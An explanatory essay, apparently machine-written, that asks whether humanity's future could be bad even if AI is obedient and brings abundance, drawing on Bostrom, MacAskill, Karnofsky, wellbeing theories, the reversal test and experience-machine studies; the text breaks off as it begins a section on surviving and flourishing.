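# Could the future be bad for humanity even if advanced AI goes well?

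## What it means for AI to go well, and for whom

Most research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concerns two kinds of disaster. People might lose control of AI systems whose goals differ from theirs, or they might keep control and use the systems to do enormous harm. A smaller body of work by philosophers, economists and AI researchers concerns what follows if neither happens.

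In one such future, AI systems run the farms, factories, hospitals and most offices, and they do what the people and institutions in charge of them want. There has been no great war or engineered plague. All ten billion people live as well-off families do today, and nobody has to work for it. Together they receive a little less than one percent of the world's income. Firms and funds reinvest the rest in machines, computing and expansion, under charters that people wrote long ago and that the AI managers follow faithfully.

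This future could still be bad for people, even though no machine has disobeyed anyone and nobody is poor. The ten billion may have nothing to do that anyone needs done. They may have no say over how the other ninety-nine percent of resources is used. They may have come to care about things their grandparents would have thought worthless, without ever deciding to. Or their lives may be pleasant but amount to a tiny part of what those resources could have supported.

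### Thin and thick success

*Thin success* means only that AI systems do what their operators intend, no catastrophe occurs, and material abundance follows. *Thick success* means thin success plus a future that is good for people.

Whether the future could be bad for humanity even if AI goes well depends on what "goes well" means. If it means thick success, a bad future is ruled out by definition. If it means thin success, the answer is yes, and no research is needed to show it, because people could have obedient AI and plenty of goods and still be miserable or waste humanity's potential. Neither answer is very useful, since the mere possibility of a bad future gives nobody a reason to change course. The more important question is how likely each kind of bad future is once thin success holds, which depends on psychology, economics, politics and ethics.

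The obedience in thin success is close to what AI researchers call alignment, in the narrow sense of the word. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) contains a standard definition: an AI is aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano deliberately left out the problem of working out which thing is right. His comparison is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the employer wants. Such an assistant can misunderstand an order, and can also carry out a foolish one to perfection. (Thin success is slightly stronger than Christiano's definition, since the systems have to do what their operators intend and not merely try.)

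Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, start from the same narrow sense and conclude that a fully aligned system will work towards bad outcomes if the people directing it have "thoughtless or even malicious goals". They worry mainly that a malicious person or group with a near-monopoly on aligned AI smarter than any human could take control of everyone else. Thin success rules out that catastrophe by definition, but it doesn't rule out bad outcomes from thoughtless goals.

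An operator is also only one part of humanity, such as a firm, a ministry, a parent or a teenager. A thousand firms could each get exactly what they asked of their AI systems and together produce a labour market or culture that none of them asked for. Some researchers use "alignment" for something more ambitious, such as AI that acts on the values of humankind, or on the values people would hold after ideal reflection. Solving alignment in that sense comes much closer to thick success. A fair amount of the disagreement over whether aligned AI would bring a good future comes from people using different definitions of alignment.

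### Bad compared with what

"Bad" can mean worse than the future could have been, worse than today, or worse than no future at all. People who switch between these meanings end up defending the mildest claim while sounding as if they had shown the most serious one.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) place possible futures on a single scale by comparing them with gambles against extinction. Near-term extinction has the value 0, and the *best feasible future* has the value 1. The best feasible future is the one humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, which they put at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future has the value *v* if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *v* of the best feasible future and probability 1 − *v* of extinction. For example, a future is worth 0.5 if it is just as good as a fair coin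 flip between the best feasible future and extinction. A future worse than extinction has a value below zero.

On this scale:

- F is worse than it could have been if *v* < 1, and the gap 1 − *v* is its *shortfall*.
- F is worse than today if *v* is lower than the value of a future that simply prolongs the present.
- F is worse than no future if *v* < 0.

Nearly every future falls short of the best feasible one, so a shortfall only justifies the word "bad" if it is large. It might be very large. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates the chance of surviving from how well things go given survival, and argues that a future could be wonderful by present standards and still fall radically short. His example is a world free of today's most glaring flaws and rich in the things people now want. He and Moorhouse describe it in more detail as a world of a hundred billion people,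 all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody, with no war, nature restored and very little animal suffering. MacAskill thinks the step from the present to that world might be very small compared with the step from that world to the best feasible ones. Calling such a world "bad" without explaining that the word refers to a shortfall would badly mislead people.

The present is also hard to define as a baseline. MacAskill's comparison counts only human lives and extends the present to last as long as the utopia. Counting animals could make the present look much worse, since Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering in animal farming may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far. Someone who accepts that will find "better than today" an easy test for a future to pass.

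Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that not every reasonable moral view allows the quantitative comparisons that the gamble scale requires. The scale also implies that anyone who gives a happy, free and peaceful world a value of 0.4 has to prefer a coin-flip between perfection and the death of everyone. Many people would refuse that bet. To be consistent, they have to conclude either that the happy world is worth far more than 0.4 or that the scale does not measure what they care about.

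### Which humanity

The phrase "for humanity" is just as ambiguous. It might mean for each person alive at the time, or for humankind as a continuing lineage whose history can go well or badly as a whole. It might also mean for the world judged impartially, counting the interests of animals and any digital minds that can feel alongside those of humans.

Most of us find it natural to judge a future by how it goes for the people alive at the time, since that is how we judge governments. The lineage reading is less familiar. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who describes the future of humanity as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects" shared by the human race. The projects include a juster society, science and philosophy, the arts, and particular cultural traditions. Adams thinks the shape of human history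 matters in addition to the quality of life of the people living at any given moment. On this view, two futures with equally happy populations could differ in value if one continued the project and the other had dropped it. How far the lineage extends is a further question. Bostrom defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, so descendants who are no longer *Homo sapiens* can belong to it.

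Whether a future counts as good can depend on which group it is judged for. Bostrom (2002), *Existential Risks*, gives an example. If part of what makes a future desirable is that it includes as many as possible of the people alive now, then even a smooth path to a magnificent civilisation eighty years from now would be a disaster on the scale of extinction. Without a breakthrough in life extension or the mass freezing of bodies, almost everyone alive now would die before that civilisation arrived. Bostrom left the underlying problem of value unresolved.

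A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, an online forum post, considered almost the same case as the ten billion people with their one percent. In the commenter's version, humans get less than one percent of world income but have a high absolute standard of living and are treated well. The commenter found that acceptable, thought it more or less the default outcome, and objected to lumping it together with a world in which AI systems keep humans poor and oppressed. By contrast, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay by a writer with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, holds that a future in which either AI or a small unelected group controls humanity is not a good one, even if people are materially well off.

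The two writers could agree on every figure about incomes and health and still disagree about whether the one-percent world is good. The commenter judges it by how people live, and by that standard it is better than today's. The essayist also considers who makes the decisions, so the same world fails if the ten billion have lost their say as well as their share. An impartial judge would also want to know what the other ninety-nine percent is used for, which neither writer mentions. If it runs machinery that feels nothing, the world is mostly waste. If it supports trillions of digital minds who live well, the world may be far better than ours, even though humans own almost none of it. If those minds suffer, the world could be worse than nothing, even with ten billion humans living comfortably in it.

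### Three theories of what is good for a person

Even if we settle on the people alive at the time, what is good for them is still an open question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, philosophers use the word *wellbeing* for what is ultimately good for a person, not just good as a means to something else. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) uses wealth as its stock example of something good only as a means.

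Theories of wellbeing are usually divided into three kinds, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to *hedonism*, a person's wellbeing is the quality of their conscious experience, so more pleasure and less suffering make a better life. According to *preference satisfaction* theories, wellbeing is getting what one wants. According to *objective list* theories, some things, such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, are good for a person in their own right, not only because they give pleasure or are wanted. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive division, but most of the literature on the long-term future relies on this one.

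For everyday purposes, the choice among the three theories hardly matters. A sick child who is cured suffers less, gets something she and her parents badly wanted, and can go back to her friends and lessons, so all three theories count the cure as a gain. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this agreement is a contingent fact about our world. It holds because we mostly help people by giving them all-purpose goods like money, education and health, which serve almost any conception of a good life, and because the things on the objective lists mostly make people feel better as well.

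Neither regularity has to hold for a civilisation that can design minds. It could build beings that exist in permanent bliss and know nothing, love nobody and never change. A hedonist would rate their lives very highly, while an objective list theorist would say they lacked almost everything of value. It could also build beings whose only wish is for things to stay as they are, and grant that wish. Their preferences would be perfectly satisfied, but they would have very little joy and none of the goods on any objective list. Something similar could happen to ordinary humans, because changing what people want may be easier than giving them what they want. The result could be a society that its members like and outsiders find appalling, which some writers call a desired dystopia.

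*Losing the Future*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the danger of AI takeover, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes galaxies full of copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much of it as possible forever. It says this would likely be "an incomprehensible tragedy" compared with a more varied happy future. Most readers will share that reaction. A committed hedonist can reply that this future seems monotonous only when imagined from outside, and that no one living in it would experience monotony. If the hedonist is right, a future of striving, friendship and art would be the mistake, because it would use resources that could have supported vastly more happiness. A civilisation that followed the wrong theory would be wrong about nearly everything it did, and obedient AI would not correct the mistake, because it would be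 carrying out the theory as instructed.

### Whimpers and flawed realization

The idea that humanity might survive, master its technology and still fail predates today's AI. In a 2002 paper, Nick Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four classes. The first three are *bangs*, *crunches* and *shrieks*. Bangs are sudden extinctions. In crunches, human life goes on but never develops into posthumanity, a stage with capacities far beyond present ones. In shrieks, humanity reaches that stage, but only in an extremely narrow version of what was possible and desirable. One of his shrieks can happen even if the AI obeys the people who control it. A small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals, and the world comes to reflect that group's peculiar values.

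*Whimpers* are the slow class, in which a posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have disappeared or survive only to a minuscule degree. Bostrom's main mechanism is competition. Digital minds can copy themselves almost instantly, so selection among them could work very fast. The activities we value may not be the most productive ones. If so, agents who spend part of their resources on "hobbies", meaning anything less than optimally productive, grow more slowly than agents who spend nothing on them.

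What happens next depends on property rights. If nobody can take the hobbyists' property, they lose ground only in relative terms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that hobbyists start with half of all wealth and grow it by 3 percent a year while their rivals manage 5 percent. After 250 years the hobbyists are about 1,600 times richer than they were, but their share of the total has dropped below one percent. That is roughly the world of the ten billion, and Bostrom said that whether it counted as a whimper would depend on how much potential went to waste. If property rights fail, the hobbyists die out. He thought the only remedy might be to steer selection deliberately, for instance by taxing the non-hobbyists. This would require a single decision-maker at the highest level, because a society that subsidises its hobbyists loses out to one that does not. He presented all this as a suggestive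 narrative and did not claim to have proved it.

By 2013 Bostrom had replaced the four classes with a new set. The relevant one here is *flawed realization*, in which humanity reaches technological maturity, with productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". This means that only a small part of the achievable value ever comes about and nobody can feasibly fix this afterwards. In one variety, *unconsummated realization*, the technology never goes to good use, for example because machines without consciousness replace biological minds and nobody is left to benefit. In the other, *ephemeral realization*, things start well and then degenerate, for example because humanity permanently splits into competing factions.

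This is a demanding standard. A century of aimlessness that people later recovered from would not meet it, though it would be bad for those who lived through it. The standard also requires a value judgement that extinction does not, as Bostrom acknowledged. He illustrated the difficulty with a fully reliable, perfectly aligned genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, one serious risk would remain, which is that humanity might choose a future that looked the most desirable of all at the time but turned out to be dismally flawed.

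### The argument

With these distinctions in hand, the case for worry can be put in five steps.

1. Thin success secures survival, obedient AI and material abundance.
2. A good future also needs realised potential, purpose, influence for people over how their world runs, and values worth having.
3. Thin success does not by itself secure any of these four.
4. The forces that follow thin success, such as competition between firms and states, consumer demand and political convenience, do not reliably secure them either.
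5. So a future in which AI succeeds could still be bad.

Premise 1 is true by definition, and premise 3 very nearly is. Premise 2 can be challenged in several ways. A hedonist will grant that people need purpose only if they are unhappy without it. The commenter who was content with one percent of world income will doubt that influence matters once living standards are high and secure. "Needs" is also ambiguous. If all four are strictly necessary, losing any one of them ruins the future. But if each only contributes to a good future, losing one makes the future less good than it could have been, and it takes further argument to show that the loss is large, let alone that the future would be worse than today or worse than no future at all.

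The main disagreement is over premise 4. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject an attractive view they call "easygoing liberalism", which holds that abundance and personal freedom are basically enough. On this view, rich and free people can find their own purposes, and what they choose is nobody else's business. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* gives the optimists some political support. It suggests that voters in a surviving democracy would not tolerate a permanent underclass, and it expects the coming decades to turn out well more likely than not. All of this depends on democracy surviving, which it does not take for granted. It also guesses that if things do go badly, the cause will be a combination of many partial failures rather than a single one. If that is right, it is a mistake to ask only whether each requirement could fail completely.

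The four requirements need separate tests because they call for different evidence. Claims about lost potential depend mostly on ethics and on how much the best futures could contain. Claims about purpose must be checked against what is known about people who already live without needing to work. Whether people would keep their influence depends on economics and political power. Whether their values would stay worth having depends on how cultures change and on what could make a change permanent.

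## How to tell a bad future from a strange one

Treating discomfort with a future as an argument against it can spoil the tests of all four requirements. For example, people might recoil from a future in which they live for centuries, have machines for friends and do no work. That reaction is sometimes a reason to think the future would be bad, but people also recoil from ways of life simply because they didn't grow up with them.

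### Strangeness and badness

A future is *strange* to someone to the extent that it departs from the norms and experiences that person is used to, so the same world can be strange to us and ordinary to the people born in it. But a world that falls far short of what was feasible, or is worse than today or worse than no future at all, is bad even if everyone in it is used to it. Slavery was an ordinary part of life in ancient Rome, and it was still bad. Surgery under anaesthetic is one of the better things that has happened to humanity, but it would have horrified a Roman, because it involves a stranger drugging you unconscious and cutting you open.

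People mistake strange futures for bad ones partly because losses are easier to see than gains. A description of a new way of life shows at once which familiar things are missing, but the reader has to imagine what replaces them. The economist Robin Hanson suspects that much of the fear of AI is fear of the future in general. People who know some history are tempted to make the opposite mistake. They have read about so many older critics who were wrong about novels, bicycles and jazz that they dismiss every objection to the future. Slow change makes this mistake worse, because if a society deteriorates gradually enough, no generation finds its own world strange and so nobody objects.

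Suppose, with invented numbers, that people recoil from 90 percent of the strange futures that are bad and from 80 percent of those that are good. Someone who started at even odds and then felt the recoil should move from 50 percent to only about 53 percent confidence that the future is bad. If people recoiled from only 10 percent of the good ones, the same feeling would justify 90 percent confidence. The strength of the horror is irrelevant here. For strong evidence, we need objections that we would be much less likely to have if the strange world were good.

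### A peasant in a modern city

Holden Karnofsky suggests in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that most people a thousand years ago could easily have taken a description of today's world for a horrible dystopia, although today's world is probably much better overall. We can work through the likely complaints by imagining a fourteenth-century English peasant spending a month in modern London.

Some of his complaints would rest on factual errors. For example, he would expect everyone in the city to starve after the first bad harvest, because hardly anyone there grows food. That would be a sensible prediction in his village. Once he understood how the food arrives, he could drop the complaint without changing any of his values.

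We would have to concede some of his other complaints. Many people don't know their neighbours' names, many of the old die among paid strangers, and the city lights hide most of the stars. He has kept a pig himself, and he is appalled to see a shed holding thousands of pigs that never go outdoors, as a fair number of Londoners are. He also can't understand how anyone sleeps when several governments own weapons that could destroy the city in an afternoon.

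He also objects that women own property and turn down the husbands their fathers prefer, that people of every religion worship in public, that banks lend at interest, and that a labourer's daughter can give orders to a lord's son. We understand why these things offend him, but we think he is wrong.

Most Londoners have stopped worrying about their souls, and this is the hardest of the peasant's complaints to classify as a bad change or merely a strange one. If he is right about God and salvation, it matters more than everything else in London. We can reject the complaint only by rejecting his theology, and the age of his outlook isn't evidence of whether it is true.

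The peasant is quite good at noticing what has been lost, but bad at judging how much it matters. He would probably be slow to notice the city's greatest achievement, that nearly all its children grow up, because deaths that don't happen are hard to see. He might be unable to understand some gains at all. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an extinct relative of ours, debating whether to raise its intelligence to the human level. The tribe could not have foreseen the technology that would follow, let alone literature, music or humour. We may be just as unable to foresee what would be good about a much better future.

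One weakness of this exercise is that we did the sorting, and we live in the city. The peasant can reply that of course we tolerate the loss of faith, since we grew up without it. But his objection doesn't apply to all of the sorting. The women of his own village could have told him what was wrong with letting fathers choose their daughters' husbands, and they had no modern upbringing to bias them. So it helps to ask the people a norm harms as well as those who are comfortable with it. The rest of our verdict on London is just the verdict of its inhabitants, and we still have to decide how far to trust inhabitants.

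### Why utopias repel their readers

People probably recoil from some good futures as well as bad ones, since nobody seems to have described a future that most readers would like to live in. Karnofsky collected utopias from existing writings, added some of his own, and asked several hundred people online to rate the most appealing ones. None averaged 4 or higher on a 5-point scale.

Karnofsky thinks utopias sound unappealing mainly because of how they are described. They sound *dull* because a description of a world without serious trouble leaves out the struggles and jokes that people bond over. They sound *homogeneous* because a writer can only describe a few ways of life in detail, and readers then imagine everyone living like that. They sound *alien* because we value many things about our lives that we couldn't list, and an invented world never contains all of them. His example is *Walden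 Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel about a community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest on art, sport and whatever else they like. Most of the sentences in a summary of the novel sound like improvements on ordinary life when read one at a time. When Karnofsky read them together, he pictured fake smiles, and people playing tennis half-heartedly while wondering what it was all for.

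The highest-rated utopia in Karnofsky's survey was an abstract one in which everyone is free to do anything that doesn't interfere with others, and technology has made everyone rich. It scored best even though most respondents were on the political left, and a version built around government did very badly. But in the winning description everyone also feels fulfilled and has strong friendships, so we can't tell from its score whether people liked the freedom or the fulfillment and friendships. Karnofsky himself complains that nobody can picture abstract utopias.

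His explanation shows that a good future would probably sound bad to us, so our dislike of a described future is weaker evidence that it would be bad. But a future that sounds dull may also be dull, since some societies are homogeneous and some lives are empty. A reader who finds a utopia dull should ask whether the description leaves out the interesting parts or the imagined world has none.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Building Weirdtopia* (2009) observes that utopias and dystopias both confirm the moral views their readers began with. A libertarian enjoys the free society, dislikes the regulated one, and feels vindicated by both. Yudkowsky therefore proposes writing a third world beside them, a *weirdtopia*, which offends one's present sensibilities but is still arguably better than the utopia. He uses public understanding of science as an example. In the utopia, most people have the equivalent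 of a degree and every child over nine understands Newton and evolution. In the dystopia, people find science boring or possibly treasonous. In the weirdtopia, science is secret, and people join closed societies with fearsome initiations, where they make the great discoveries for themselves because nobody has told them the answers.

Someone might come to like that world, at least if the secrecy didn't delay medicine. Their first reaction would then have been only to its strangeness. Yudkowsky adds that some of our sensibilities are right and that plenty of weird ideas are bad, so the exercise can't show that any particular future is good. Readers also differ on what seems strange to begin with. His sexual utopia, in which jealousy has disappeared and sex in public bothers no one, already sounded like a weirdtopia to one commenter.

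### The reversal test, applied to very long lives

Bostrom and Ord offer a more systematic check for *status quo bias*, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. In one study they cite, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable supply, 60.2 percent preferred what they already had and 5.7 percent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group was getting. In that second group, 58.3 percent preferred their own service and 5.8 percent preferred the reliable one.

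The *reversal test* is a way to check for this bias in judgements about large changes. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, we ask whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present amount is better than any nearby amount, and they need to give a reason. Without one, we may suspect that they prefer the present amount because it is the present one.

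Very long lives are a natural test case, since obedient AI might speed up medical research enormously. Suppose someone proposes adding thirty healthy years to the average life. The usual objection is that life would lose its urgency and meaning if death were too far off.

Let *g*(*L*) be how good the world is when healthy life lasts *L* years, and let *L*₀ be today's figure. The objector believes that *g*(*L*₀ + 30) < *g*(*L*₀). The reverse question is whether the world would be better if people lost thirty healthy years. Bostrom and Ord point out that the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the American government, came close to asking itself this. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the council worried that too long a life might diminish its worth. It noticed that this argument might also count against the past century's gains, when average life expectancy in the United States rose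 by thirty years, but said it would not favour going back. So it appears to hold that *g*(*L*₀ − 30) < *g*(*L*₀) as well. Together, these views imply that the lifespan Americans happened to have reached when the council was writing is better than the nearby alternatives, both longer and shorter.

The objector could try to explain the coincidence by saying that evolution set our lifespan at the right length, but natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants and has no tendency to make lives go well. The objector could also say that the change would be too disruptive, since pensions, careers and inheritance are all built around current lifespans. Such *transition costs* can be decisive. Bostrom and Ord grant that making everyone four inches taller might not be worth the new doors and clothes. The balance looks different for long lives, because most of the disruption would happen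 once, while the extra years would be permanent.

A better answer is that long lives would slow the replacement of judges, professors and dictators. This drawback deserves weight because it would be permanent rather than transitional. But to pass the test, the objector would have to show that today's lifespan strikes the right balance between years of life and turnover among the powerful, and that shorter lives with faster turnover would not be better. Term limits seem a less drastic way to keep the powerful from staying too long.

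Bostrom and Ord also have a *double reversal test*, which takes transition costs and risk into account from the start. Applied to ageing, the test begins with a pollutant that is about to shorten everyone's healthy life. Doctors can slow ageing by just enough to cancel the effect, and nearly everyone would say they should. Decades later the pollutant is about to disappear, so people will live longer unless someone intervenes. We could hold lives at their old length by keeping the pollutant or taking up heavy smoking. If that sounds absurd, it's hard to explain why slowing ageing would be wrong in a world that never had the pollutant, since people end up with the same long lives.

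The test has limits that matter more for AI futures than for the modest enhancements Bostrom and Ord had in mind. They say in a footnote that it gives a less definite verdict on very large changes. It would be a coincidence if the best lifespan were within a few years of ours, but not if it were somewhere between ours and ten thousand years. So someone can accept thirty more years and reject ten thousand without showing bias.

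The test also needs a quantity that can increase or decrease. A person who has never had an AI companion cannot have fewer, so there's nothing to reverse. We can restate the worry as a fear that AI companions might leave us with too little human contact. But many people who worry about this think we already have too little and would welcome more, so they aren't defending the status quo, and their objection passes the test. Bostrom and Ord accept that views of this kind can pass. Their example is the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement of children and also seems to think that parents already control their children too much.

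Clarke (2016) argues that the burden of proof in the test needs clarifying, that critics of a change have a way to meet it which Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they supposed. Attachment is another reply, and it deserves more room than Bostrom and Ord gave it. A parent would not exchange a child for a slightly cleverer one, and this isn't a bias. People can reasonably care about a particular language, landscape or craft because they have lived with it. Bostrom and Ord agree that emotional reactions to a change count among its consequences, but they point to evidence that people overestimate how long such feelings last. Attachment also gives us a reason to let people keep what they love and to change things slowly, but it gives the next generation, who will love other things, much less reason to forgo an improvement.

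### Asking the inhabitants

If outsiders are such poor judges, we could let the people who will live in a future judge it. Two bloggers, Rudolf and Florence, lean this way in an essay on the benefits of AI. They say people often assume others would be unhappy in a world without scarcity, and suggest this may reflect people's general tendency to think they are happier than their peers. They expect such a world to have petty status games as well as joy and love, and they question whether anyone has the right to refuse people that life if they want it.

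One difficulty is *hedonic adaptation*, the tendency of people's feelings to drift back towards their earlier level after a change for better or worse. Lottery winners are the standard example. If satisfaction depends on how people's circumstances compare with what they are used to, an improvement raises it only until they get used to the change. With complete adaptation, the inhabitants of a splendid world and a shabby one would report the same satisfaction. Adaptation probably isn't complete, because Rudolf and Florence report a correlation of 0.79 across countries between life satisfaction and the logarithm of income per head, which would be surprising if people adapted fully to being poor. But even partial adaptation makes contentment a weak guide to how much better one world is than another.

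*Adaptive preferences*, which concern what people want rather than how they feel, pose a deeper problem than hedonic adaptation. A preference is adaptive if someone formed it because the alternatives were closed to them and would probably not hold it if those alternatives were open. A girl who grows up where no girl goes to school may sincerely say she doesn't want to learn to read. Adjusting to circumstances is also a normal part of growing up, and it isn't always suspect. A man of thirty who stops wanting to be a professional footballer has learned something about his abilities, and he would explain his change of mind the same way even if a club offered him a place.

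When a whole society's preferences are like this, its members may defend arrangements that are ruining their own lives or somebody else's. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord sorts permanent dystopias by whether nobody, only a few people, or most people want them, and he calls the last kind a *desired dystopia*. A civilisation could become one by never recognising some grave form of harm. Its citizens could then sincerely and unanimously approve of their world because nobody counts the victims as citizens. If the victims are animals or digital minds, a survey of the human population won't include them.

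Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) is the natural test case. The World State has abolished war, want and most illness, and it engineers and raises children. Romantic love has gone, and one young man recalls with horror having to wait nearly four weeks for a woman he wanted. Nearly everyone is content and often says so. A visitor called the Savage demands poetry, danger and sin instead. When the Controller, who governs there, tells him that he is also asking for typhoid, syphilis and old age, he accepts those too.

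Karnofsky suspects that this kind of transformation "writes itself", because any world described in such detail will strike readers as dull, homogeneous and alien. He is partly right. The end of monogamy is strange, and if it were the only change, the reversal test would be awkward for Huxley's readers. The Savage's bargain is also a false choice, since curing typhoid doesn't require a government to suppress poetry. Huxley himself wrote in a later foreword that he should have offered the Savage a third option.

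Other features of the World State are bad on any view that looks beyond how people feel. The State deliberately stunts the embryos of its lower castes so that they'll be fit only for dull work and happy doing it. It then conditions every child, awake and asleep, to love the life assigned to them. Their contentment would be excellent evidence in favour of the World State if they could have turned out discontented. But the Controllers could have produced the same contentment under nearly any arrangements, including far worse ones, so it is weak evidence that the society is good, just as the outsider's recoil is weak evidence that it is bad. A hedonist can reply that the happiness is real wherever it came from, and that the novel's readers are the prejudiced ones.

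### The experience machine

The hedonist's reply has received unusual experimental attention because of a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that can give you any experience you like. You float in a tank while it stimulates your brain, and you believe you are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life, and he expected people to refuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reconstructs the argument as an inference to the best explanation: most people refuse a life that would feel better, and the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for a person in itself, so hedonism is false.

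Status quo bias is a rival explanation, because everyone who considers Nozick's question believes that they already live in reality. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by reversing the scenario and asking students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place inside a machine. They then chose whether to unplug. When unplugging meant waking up in a maximum-security prison, 87 percent chose to stay in the machine. When it meant waking up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 percent stayed. When he said nothing about the life outside, 54 percent chose reality, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education.

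Roughly five people in six refuse Nozick's original offer. If they refused only out of attachment to the status quo, about five in six of De Brigard's students should have stayed in the machine, and if they refused only because they value reality, about five in six should have left it. The almost even split in the last figure suggests that both motives are at work. We can't conclude much more than that, because each version went to only 24 students and De Brigard never asked them Nozick's own question. Leaving the machine would also mean leaving everyone they knew, so some may have stayed out of loyalty to those people.

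In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) ran a larger and more careful series. He gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios each. With Nozick's version, 84 percent preferred reality. In the scenario he considered least biased, students advised a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half outside it, so neither option is his status quo. His time in the machine was far more enjoyable, and about 55 percent said he should choose the machine.

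That is a swing of about 40 percentage points. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 points to removing distracting details from the story, 12 to having people choose for a stranger instead of themselves, and 12 to neutralising the status quo. On these figures, status quo bias explains about one in seven of the original refusals. The share might be higher, since choosing for a stranger also removes people's attachment to their own present lives, and the size of each step could depend on the order in which Weijers made the changes. Many people also refused without engaging with the question. According to the encyclopedia, 34 percent of those who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's study resisted the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down.

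Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, found a flaw in the Boris scenario. Because Boris enjoys himself so much more in the machine, someone can value reality for its own sake and still advise him to plug in, just as someone can value honesty and still lie to save a life. Rowland rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy and long. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 chose reality. Seven of the eight who chose the machine had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. A hedonist should have been indifferent between the two lives, but only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference.

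| Study | Choice | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2014 | Nozick's original, for oneself | 16% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Already in the machine; life outside not described | 46% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Already in the machine; a prison outside | 87% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Already in the machine; wealth in Monaco outside | 50% |
| Weijers, 2014 | For Boris; the machine far more enjoyable | about 55% |
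| Rowland, 2017 | For Boris; both lives equally enjoyable | under 10% |
| Weijers, 2018 | For oneself; the machine far more enjoyable | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | The same, with family and friends in machines of their own | 68% |

These results are more consistent than the papers' titles suggest. Status quo bias explains some of the usual refusal to enter the machine, but not all of it. When enjoyment is equal, nearly everyone prefers reality, so they give it some weight, though even a tiny weight would break a tie. When the machine offers much more enjoyment, roughly half think the machine is the better option. The last two rows, which come from workshop slides, suggest that much of what people want from reality is the company of those they love. De Brigard's 2025 chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, draws a stronger conclusion, which is hard to reconcile with Rowland's numbers. But those numbers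 only measure what people prefer, and a widespread preference for reality doesn't prove that reality is good for anyone.

### Tests, and a case where they conflict

De Brigard came close to asking the inhabitants of a strange world whether they approve of it once they know the truth, though that wasn't his purpose. His experiment suggests a better test of a future than whether its people are content. We can ask whether they would endorse their world if they had full information, including how they came to have their preferences and what other lives were possible. The test has to count everyone affected as an inhabitant, or a desired dystopia will pass it. Information alone may not be enough, since a citizen of the World State could learn everything about her conditioning and the conditioning might still hold.

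So we should also ask whether people could leave their world or change it. Karnofsky cites Nozick's utopia, a framework in which anyone unhappy with their community can move to another or found one. Being able to leave helps those who do, and it makes the approval of those who stay better evidence about their world, because they could have left. But people need somewhere to go and the skills to live there. The World State in *Brave New World* sends a few troublesome intellectuals to islands, but this doesn't help the workers it stunted before birth.

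The remaining question is whether our objection survives the reversal test, or whether we would object to any change from what we know. The peasant's complaint about the pigs does well on this test, since he would hardly want them to have even less room, but the council's doubts about longer lives do badly.

The answers to these questions will sometimes conflict. Suppose the twenty thousand people in a town spend nearly all their time with AI companions, which are patient, funny and honest about what they are. Most of the adults moved there from ordinary cities. They know how the companions work and who adjusts them, nine in ten say they have never been happier, and they can leave on an hourly train. The town passes the tests of informed endorsement and exit. We object that its people have almost no human contact. This objection passes the reversal test because most of us would like more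 human contact than we have now, so we aren't merely defending the present.

An objection that survives the test isn't a product of that one bias, but it may still be wrong. The adults have lived both ways, so they can judge how their own lives are going better than we can. Their children have never had to keep a friend who gets bored or takes offence, so the train is of little use to them, and if they grow up to prefer the companions, that may well be an adaptive preference. We can reasonably demand that the children spend their school years among other children and then choose. If most of them still go back to the companions, an objective list theorist can keep objecting, but the rest of us would have little to say against the town except that it is strange.

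## Why survival and abundance may leave most value unrealised

A future can be pleasant, and its people can endorse it while fully informed, even if it achieves very little of the value its resources made possible. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that we should expect something like this if humanity survives the century. Abundance and obedient AI would not prevent it, because the losses he has in mind come from how people choose to use their wealth.

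### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill splits the expected value of the long-term future into two factors:

expected value ≈ *S* × *F*

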